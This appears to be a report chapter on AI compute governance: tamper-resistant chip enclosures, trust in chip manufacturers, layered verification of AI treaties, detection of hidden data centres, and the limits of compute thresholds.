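A fair voting rule is of little use if one country built the processor that counts the votes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules. They think this duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. It would also let each bloc disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output. With three processors and a majority vote, the device could keep working if one gave a wrong output, but the rivals would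 need a third supplier they both trust.

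## Physical tampering and trust in chip makers

A licence check, an operation counter or a guarantee processor restricts a chip only while nobody has altered it. Ordinary chip security mostly protects a machine from outsiders on its owner's behalf, but in compute governance the owner may be the attacker. Such an owner can keep the chip in its own building for years, practise on spare chips and, if it is a state, use a laboratory that specialises in taking chips apart.

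Current products offer little protection against such an owner. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and chip makers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from what they promise customers. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used limited physical access and a device that cost less than €50 to extract sensitive data from servers with Intel and AMD confidential computing. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a later attack that requires control of the server's software, brief physical access, and hardware costing under $200. Both attacks break the CPU's protection, on which the GPU's protection also depends.

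Baker and colleagues expect mechanisms inside AI chips to have irreparable flaws unless someone works hard to prevent them. Because the same chip runs the work and checks it, better security can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which a manufacturer in a hurry to sell has little reason to do. Small circuits may also lack room for enough protection. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block in Petrie's embedded off-switches once designers add protection against voltage disturbances and against attackers who measure the circuit's power use. Such protection, which bank cards also need, takes up space and power.

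### Seals, sensors and keys

A tamper-evident device only leaves traces that an inspector can find, whereas a tamper-responsive one reacts during the break-in, usually by erasing its keys or disabling itself. Designers can use both alongside measures that limit what an attacker gains from each chip.

| Defence | What it detects or prevents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Opening or moving a device between inspections | Someone has to examine the seal or the footage |
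| Sensor-lined enclosure | A break-in while it is happening | Needs constant power and can raise false alarms |
| Automatic erasure or self-disablement | Use of the keys or the chip after a break-in | Has to finish before the attacker can stop it |
| A different key in each chip | Use of one stolen key to imitate other chips | The stolen key can still imitate its own chip |
| Inspection of random samples | Tampering with many chips | Will probably miss a handful of altered chips |

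In FlexHEG, the enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues describe a version that works roughly as follows:

1. A fine electrical conductor runs back and forth through the enclosure's wall. A circuit measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it.
2. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and rapid changes in temperature.
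3. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner unplugs the device. Losing the battery also counts as a break-in.
4. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secrets and blows microscopic fuses throughout the chip, using energy stored nearby. Circuits that depend on those fuses, such as the ones that multiply numbers, stop working for good.

False alarms are therefore expensive. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, an owner of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose ten chips a year, or $300,000, which is only 0.1% of what the chips cost. A cooling failure that set off every sensor in the building, or a saboteur who found a way to trigger them all, would be far worse, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody can trigger the response on a large scale.

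An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery, using a physically unclonable function. The device measures small physical irregularities, in this case in the conductor inside the wall, and calculates its secret key from them. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key it needs to sign reports and decrypt its data. Petrie and Aarne caution that calculating the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a thousandth of a second. Some attacks might therefore be over before the device detected that it could no longer calculate its key.

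A chip that loses its key may still be able to compute. The manufacturer could prevent this by encrypting something the chip needs, such as its firmware, so that only the correct key unlocks it. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could use it on every chip. Individual keys limit the damage only if the chips share no valuable secret, so that an attacker who has opened one enclosure has to start again on the next.

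### Enclosures for AI servers

Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though an older IBM device was broken. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders cannot tell how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

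AI chips produce much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated what would happen if a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres sent all its heat through a copper wall 2 cm thick. For power P, area A, thickness L and copper's thermal conductivity k, the temperature difference across the wall is

(P / A) × (L / k) = (700 / 0.00082) × (0.02 / 401) ≈ 43 °C.

With the outer surface at 20 °C, the chip would reach about 63 °C, which is acceptable. A chip that produced twice as much heat from the same area would reach about 105 °C. The calculation leaves out the joint between the chip and the copper. Keeping the outside at 20 °C also takes strong cooling. A thinner wall would help, but the wall has to leave room for the sensors. Other options are to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second liquid circuit at the wall, or to blow air through a metal foam too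 dense for tools to get through.

A larger enclosure, around a whole server or rack, would be quicker to design because it need not fit closely around a particular chip. But any attacker or repair technician who opened it would have access to all the chips at once. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days. Restarting the machine fixes many failures, so technicians would need to open the rack less often than that. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre described earlier, a rack would need a new GPU about once every three years, and its other parts would also need repairs.

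Anti-tamper radio may be a way to monitor a space that large. Antennas inside the case measure how radio waves reflect off its contents, and a probe or a moved component changes the pattern. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the inside of the case to learn how the system reacts, even though the complexity of the reflections makes it seem hard to fool. This would be easier for an owner who has a second identical server.

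The start-up TamperSec, founded by Jonathan Happel, is developing enclosures for AI hardware with layers of sensors, networks of conductive traces and shielding. The company says they prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip and stop attackers from disabling governance functions. These claims appear in a recruitment notice that gives no price, cooling capacity or test results. The 5% overhead that Aarne and Petrie mention for FlexHEG's security measures is an illustration, so it cannot substitute for this missing information.

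A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) demonstrated a more drastic response, a small explosive in the heatsink that destroys the GPU. The speaker argued that this is more certain than erasing data and cheaper than custom-made destructive parts. It would be hard to persuade a company with 10,000 GPUs and technicians working among them to accept this. Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that create no serious new safety hazard.

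Enclosures added to existing hardware could be ready sooner than redesigned chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build FlexHEG into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI. But with added enclosures, a smuggler could divert bare chips before they reach the factory that seals them. One remedy is to pair each AI chip with a particular guarantee processor, without which the chip won't run, but this again requires changing the chip.

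### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the grounds that even a state could not plausibly afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time. If each attack also leaves a mark, the state has to expect inspectors to find some of them, so the defence only needs to make cheating not worth the risk.

Random inspection strengthens this argument. Suppose a government alters 500 of its 10,000 chips to hide a training run. Inspectors who examine 60 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. Aarne and Petrie also propose that each device record when it was switched off, so that inspectors could ask about unexplained gaps.

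But Aarne and Petrie point out that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system. The same 60 inspections would have a 0.6% chance of including that device, and the owner could have copied the model anywhere before the inspection. To prevent this kind of theft, the enclosure has to protect the key during the break-in.

Inspectors may also discover tampering too late. If they come every three months, the 29-day training run from the earlier example can start and finish between visits. Finding the broken seals afterwards is still useful if other countries can respond with sanctions or withhold further chips, and if the new model has not already given the cheater an advantage that outweighs these penalties. Petrie and colleagues therefore limit tamper evidence to cases where inspectors can examine the chips and nobody has to prevent misuse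 immediately.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, which wants to avoid being caught, from an overt one, which does not care. Tamper evidence can deter a government that wants to remain in a treaty, but not one that has decided to leave, because that government can expel the inspectors and break the seals. Enforcing a promise about what chips will do in the future therefore requires a device that disables itself when its owner tries to remove the controls.

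Tamper-evident seals do not deter people who hold smuggled chips, because inspectors do not know where the chips are and will not see a broken seal. Inspectors may notice that a chip is missing from its registered owner's building, which is evidence against that owner but does not stop whoever now has the chip from using it. An expiring licence might, provided that the enclosure prevents them from removing the licence check.

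Tamper evidence therefore seems sufficient for enforcing rules on large training runs in declared data centres, provided the parties to the agreement want it to last. Such rules would cover much of what a treaty might require. Tamper evidence is a poor basis for export controls, because the likely violator has already taken the chip beyond the reach of inspectors.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

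The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps records of declared nuclear material, seals containers, films storage areas and sends inspectors. Much of this could also be done at data centres, most of which already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being detected. They suggest using several kinds of seal and sensor together.

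Intelligence agencies have helped the IAEA identify suspected nuclear facilities, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to help find undeclared AI sites too, by looking for unexplained buildings, front companies and researchers who suddenly change their habits.

The analogy with nuclear safeguards is weaker in other respects. A sealed container of nuclear material can stay shut for years, while a working GPU needs power, cooling, data connections and occasional repair. Inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by reweighing it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can swab long afterwards, whereas a computation leaves no comparable residue on a chip once the owner wipes its memory.

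Cameras are also more sensitive in a data centre, because the video has to show that nobody is opening the servers but must not reveal what they are computing. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors. Governments would have more reason to keep out inspectors who could also disable chips.

### China's questions about the H20

Buyers worry that the manufacturer or its government has hidden something in the chip. The best-known dispute concerns the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and to submit evidence.

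The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and later argued publicly against kill switches of any kind.

The summons identified no hidden circuit or piece of code, so it is not evidence that the H20 had one. China also had a commercial reason to make its companies nervous about American chips, since it wants them to buy Chinese ones. Still, the question was fair, because the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May and a Chinese buyer could not tell from the outside whether Nvidia had prepared for it.

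Nvidia's denial is hard to check for the same reason. A laboratory can test whether a chip meets its specification, but a hidden function might stay inactive until it receives a particular signal, and no laboratory can try every possible signal. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so it could add a function to a chip that has already been sold and inspected, if the owner installs the update.

### What outsiders can establish about a chip

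According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), hidden circuits are mainly a risk during a chip's design and early manufacturing, whereas attacks that read secrets from its power use or timing are more common once it is in use. Even the company that sells a chip may not know everything in it. A specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about the security of the circuit designs that chip companies license from others.

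Publishing the design of a security processor lets rival governments look for hidden functions themselves. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already offer suitable designs. The design of an AI chip is much less likely to be published because it is full of trade secrets. This is one reason to put the guarantee processor on a separate, simpler chip.

A published design can still contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. They suggest that rival countries design the most sensitive parts together and make each other justify every choice. This scrutiny matters most for the enclosure, because engineers have no mathematical proof that a physical barrier meets its specification, as they sometimes do for a program or logic circuit.

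The next difficulty is showing that the factory built the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc keep staff at the plant and that someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor. They also propose assigning chips to laboratories and customers at random, so that a saboteur who altered one batch could not send it to a friendly laboratory or a chosen victim.

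They would also take about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing and imaging. If a saboteur has altered n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999^n.

If one device in a thousand is tested at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is under 10% when 100 devices have been altered, 63% when 1,000 have, and 95% when 3,000 have. Testing the self-disablement mechanism ruins the device, but losing one in a thousand adds only about 0.1% to production costs.

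If the laboratory recognises only half of the altered devices it examines, the chance of finding at least one when 1,000 have been altered falls from 63% to 39%. Sampling also cannot expose a weakness in the approved design, because devices with that weakness would still match the design.

Tracking records could reveal that someone swapped a chip between the factory and the data centre. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of the chip maker AMD called for evidence of where each device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. Such records do not protect against a function that the manufacturer deliberately included.

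*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the possible attacks on chips from design through manufacturing and the defences against them, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues apply this finding to a highly capable adversary. They list malicious licensed designs, changes to the silicon too subtle for ordinary inspection to detect, and substitution of a chip inside its package. No software update can repair any of these after delivery.

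Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral organisations would do the checking, using data shared through methods that don't expose trade secrets. This is sensible for guarantee processors, which are small and come in few types. It is much more demanding for an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Finding an organisation that both the US and Chinese governments consider neutral may be harder than imaging the chips.

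Rivals can also arrange the work so that they need to trust each other less. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. The builder would have a strong incentive to make them secure, and could not easily exploit a secret weakness in them because the chips would be in the other side's data centres. Alternatively, one bloc's enclosure could fit inside another's. Building for the other side would not suit the guarantee processor, because the builder could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict the other side's chips. For that part, Aarne and Petrie suggest the paired processors described earlier, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match.

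Cankaya and colleagues' gateway avoids the problem by using no processor that both sides have to trust, but it can check only what enters and leaves the building. Controls inside the chip can do more, including stopping a violation, but they require a buyer such as China to accept hardware that nobody can yet fully verify.

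## What combinations of mechanisms can enforce

An untrustworthy chip is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A regulator checking that a shipment stayed in Malaysia needs the chips only to identify themselves and respond quickly. A government relying on a rival's promise not to train a dangerous model needs evidence about every large data centre in that country, including undeclared ones.

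### Export controls

An export regulator has to check who bought the chips, whether they are still at the agreed site and who is using them. A registry of serial numbers and checks on the buyer come first, because every later check compares the chips with the registry. The regulator can then use timed, signed replies to check all the connected chips.

Suppose a customer in Malaysia bought 5,000 chips and has sent 200 of them to China. An inspector who asks for randomly chosen chips to be sent to an embassy would have to request about 75 for a 95% chance of including one of the 200. If every chip has to reply to a landmark server, the inspector can identify the 200 immediately and request ten of them. A few random requests are still worthwhile, because an owner who has extracted the keys can fake the replies but cannot produce the chips.

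Audits of cloud providers, checked against the same registry, have to show who is using the chips. The main gap is that a barred company can rent through a front company with convincing papers.

The regulator can punish a buyer by refusing it more chips, which requires no special hardware but doesn't stop smuggled chips that are already running. Expiring licences could stop them, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends an early firmware version for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. That is a reasonable place to start, because a licence would be useful there even if it only stopped ordinary smugglers.

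### Domestic safety rules

A domestic regulator has to check how much compute went into a model, how the model behaves, and whether customers get the version that passed the tests. It can demand documents, question staff and fine the company. In Ansari's view, billing records, identity checks, workload recognition and providers' power to close accounts are enough to enforce reporting and licensing rules.

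Those records would not reveal that the developer in the earlier example reported 30% utilisation instead of 40%, but the engineers who ran the job would know. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. Employees could confidentially see some of what their company had told the regulator, meet officials regularly, and perhaps receive a reward for reporting a violation. A regulator could set up such a programme long before a trustworthy FLOP meter is on sale.

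To check the model, the regulator needs auditors with enough access to find unfamiliar failures. It also needs tests run in enclaves, so that customers can confirm they are using the version that passed.

This combination does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because no customer is there to check them. The tests may also be poor. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model scored below some limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

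### What a treaty needs and what exists

Rival governments have no legal power over each other's companies, and each must assume the other might falsify evidence. Ansari rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms. Some appear in more than one row because different versions of them are at different stages.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload recognition with honest customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licensing based on reports |
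| Near-term engineering | Workload recognition against evasion; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries; commercial attestation; outside limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Research and development | On-chip FLOP meters; workload attestation; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
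| Speculative | Approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

Ansari's core set for a treaty consists of FLOP meters, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection and controls on chipmaking supplies. The first four still need research, so Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature.

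The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, not an expert survey, and secret or commercial projects may be further along. Inspection is also part of the core set and available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace immature technology, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A treaty could therefore begin before the hardware is ready if the parties accepted much more intrusive visits.

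### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of a treaty on large-scale AI into four claims:

- The declared work happened as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A violator will falsify whichever claim inspectors are least able to check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false training records but only 20% of hidden data centres, a careful government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the treaty's real detection rate would be close to 20%. Replaying declared training more precisely would not raise that rate.

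The proposed remedy is six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to address all four claims without the others.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of code, data and results | Flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned network hardware |
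| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings, with replays of declared work | Measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers and accidental disclosures | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informers, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

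Several mediocre layers can give good protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are six layers, three technical and three that depend on people, and each has a 40% chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6^6, or about 5%. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the other three, there would effectively be only two layers, and the chance of a miss would be 0.6^2, or 36%.

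The layers can also strengthen one another. A government that wants to corrupt its chips needs people to find a flaw, alter the design or open the devices, and any of them might reveal the effort. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and the company tests for anomalies.

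Some weaknesses affect more than one layer, though. For example, a compromised chip factory could affect the signed records, and also the trusted cluster that replays the work if that cluster uses the same kind of chip. A verifier can reduce this risk by replaying some work on its own hardware.

A small, disciplined team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informers all at once. Frontier AI used to be hard to build with so few people. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about a project. Builders and maintenance staff could still report a large hidden data centre, so it would be harder to keep secret than a forbidden experiment inside a declared one.

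Chips that block prohibited workloads work against hidden data centres only after someone has found the chip factories and the older chips that lack the feature. Finding them takes inspections, satellites and intelligence, so the chips partly depend on other enforcement mechanisms.

Governments still have to respond to the evidence the layers produce. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating, demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown, and imposing partial penalties. For a serious violation, the other parties could impose sanctions, withhold chips or stop complying themselves. Refusing to cooperate can also count as a violation, so a government cannot escape suspicion just by expelling the inspectors.

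### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three problems: keeping declared chips compliant, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

The reasoning depends on what governments could do as a last resort. They can cut the power to a declared data centre and have inspectors confirm that it stays off, but they can't do this to a data centre they don't know about. They can also halt the production of new chips, which depends on TSMC and three makers of memory for AI chips: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

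Many such buildings could be missing from the public record. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's frontier chips, about 3 million, to identified facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners elsewhere. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

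Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100-class chips covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. The 10-megawatt lower limit for detection comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four buildings are weak evidence for an exact limit, but a limit is plausible because smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

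The training times in this table assume the same chips and 40% utilisation as in the earlier examples.

| Chips | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 8 years | 289 days |

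Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see, although cryptocurrency mines, smelters and ordinary data centres also draw steady loads of that size. At 100 kilowatts, a steady load is hard to pick out among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

Deliberate concealment could hide larger sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips on the seabed. The cluster would draw 150–200 megawatts, but satellites would probably detect its heat only in calm, shallow water. Its construction would be easier to notice, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the power cables.

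Maintenance is the greater obstacle. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day, and technicians could not reach a loose cable in a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues think underground sites or disguised factories are more likely hiding places. Technicians could make repairs there, but more people would have to know about the sites.

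Human sources therefore have to do much of the searching. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have officials interview researchers, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems. It needs such methods because its limits are very low. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor clusters above 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the smallest clusters satellites can reliably find. Two other proposals would set the ban at 10^27 FLOP. A 10,000-chip cluster would take about eight years to reach that limit, so a violator who wanted to reach it sooner would have to build a cluster that is much easier to see.

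The claim that detection fails first is convincing if the parties are willing to switch chips off whenever they have doubts, but less so if they want data centres to keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a falling threshold does not by itself weaken the control of declared chips, because each chip is monitored individually. But a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would take under 1% of a 100,000-chip data centre's yearly capacity, as noted earlier, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take under 0.1%. Baker and colleagues expect small violations to fit within the margin of error of power sensors. Until a verifier can see what each chip is computing, checks on busy declared data centres could fail as early as the search for hidden ones.

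*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and distributed training lets many small sites train a model together. Tracking should work well for chips made after an agreement begins, but it cannot locate chips that disappeared before then.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Compute thresholds are useful only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a year from now, which a hundred H100s could perform in about seven weeks.

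A regulator can lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction brings more universities and ordinary companies under surveillance. A treaty could also restrict research into better algorithms. Barnett thinks the small number of leading researchers would make this easier to monitor, for example through regular interviews. But a state may refuse to open a classified programme, and interviews would help little if AI systems were doing the research.

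Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given level of capability forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while societies prepare for the same abilities to become cheap. This argument is good where a defence exists, such as repairing software before more people can attack it, but weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to defend against.

**Distillation.** *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics test, while a model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7% with nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The difference in size explains a factor of at most about 29, so the small model's compute figure seems to cover only the distillation step, not its earlier training or its teacher's training.

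The comparison therefore exaggerates the saving for someone starting from nothing, but it is more accurate for someone who can download a base model and query a stronger one as a teacher. The EU's guidelines also let a provider leave out the training of such a teacher. A regulator can respond by attaching duties to the teacher's training run, even if its developer never releases the model. This does not help if the teacher's weights are public or its developer is in another country.

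A developer can also make a smaller model more capable during inference by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference. In its illustration, a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 FLOP in a model that uses more compute on each answer.

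Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which the verifier would already be monitoring. That seems right for a company running thousands of automated researchers. The argument is weaker for someone who wants a single weapon design, because a model that took 10,000 or more GPUs to train can run on a few.

**Older and consumer chips.** Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, and Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt them. They would put older data-centre chips without FlexHEG on a registry and accept that some people will have small amounts of unmonitored compute. The evidence so far supports the exemption, since the Pluralis run, mostly on consumer GPUs, used only about 1/400 of the compute set as the EU's threshold. The exemption would become dangerous if that much compute were enough to train a harmful model.

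**New chip factories.** Experts disagree about how far behind China's chip industry is. Ansari cites one assessment in which parts of it are generations behind and another in which some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. American export controls don't cover advanced chips made in China, but a treaty that included China could put inspectors in its factories too. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible to make frontier chips covertly, and a hidden factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. The two approaches conflict somewhat, because very strict export controls can push a rival to build the industry that a later treaty would have to inspect.

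Researchers have not settled whether these weaknesses make compute thresholds a bad idea. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps: supporters of well-designed thresholds, critics who call compute a poor proxy for risk, and people who would use it only alongside more direct measures of risk. Thresholds could combine compute with test results, or apply to organisations instead of single models. Compute seems most defensible as a way to decide whom to examine first, because a regulator can estimate it before there is a model to test. Regulators should not use it to declare a small model safe.

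### How long the hardware would take

Ansari says on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, and credits both figures to *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. That report's summary, from January 2024, gives only the development estimate of "as little as 18 months" of work by leading firms, mainly to make the chips resistant to tampering.

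Petrie and Aarne's later estimates for FlexHEG, given earlier, are similar, but Aarne worked on both reports, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

If leading firms began in January 2027, the two stages would end between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments impose such features, to last until between 2032 and 2036. Even the fastest schedule would therefore finish around the earliest date that this concentration could end.

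Progress in algorithms makes the delay more serious. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold improvement each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 420 in five and a half years. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would then take 2.4 × 10^22, which a single server with eight H100s could supply in less than three months. AI that helps with research could speed this up further, and METR was already assessing such an effect at Anthropic in November 2026. New chips could still help govern the largest training runs of the 2030s, but they would arrive too late to contain 2026-level capabilities.

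Deployment can be gradual. CNAS proposes firmware licences first, then tamper-evident chips, and finally tamper-proof ones. New chips may also soon supply most of the world's computing capacity. If capacity doubled every year, chips made in the two years after a redesign would provide three-quarters of it. But Barnett warns that the absolute amount left untracked matters as well as the share. The remaining quarter would equal all the capacity that existed before the redesign.

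Retrofitting avoids the wait for old chips to wear out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Taps and sensors can also be added to working data centres. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements might require one device per chip, or 20.2 million devices for the chips Epoch AI counted. One device per rack of 72 chips would require about 280,000 devices but produce larger errors.

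Retrofits also take time, because someone has to make the devices, install them and let the other side inspect them. Work that began in January 2027 could plausibly produce a tested design by the end of 2028, well before redesigned chips became common. If a treaty were needed sooner, the parties would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and interviews, and switch off the chips whose use they could not verify.
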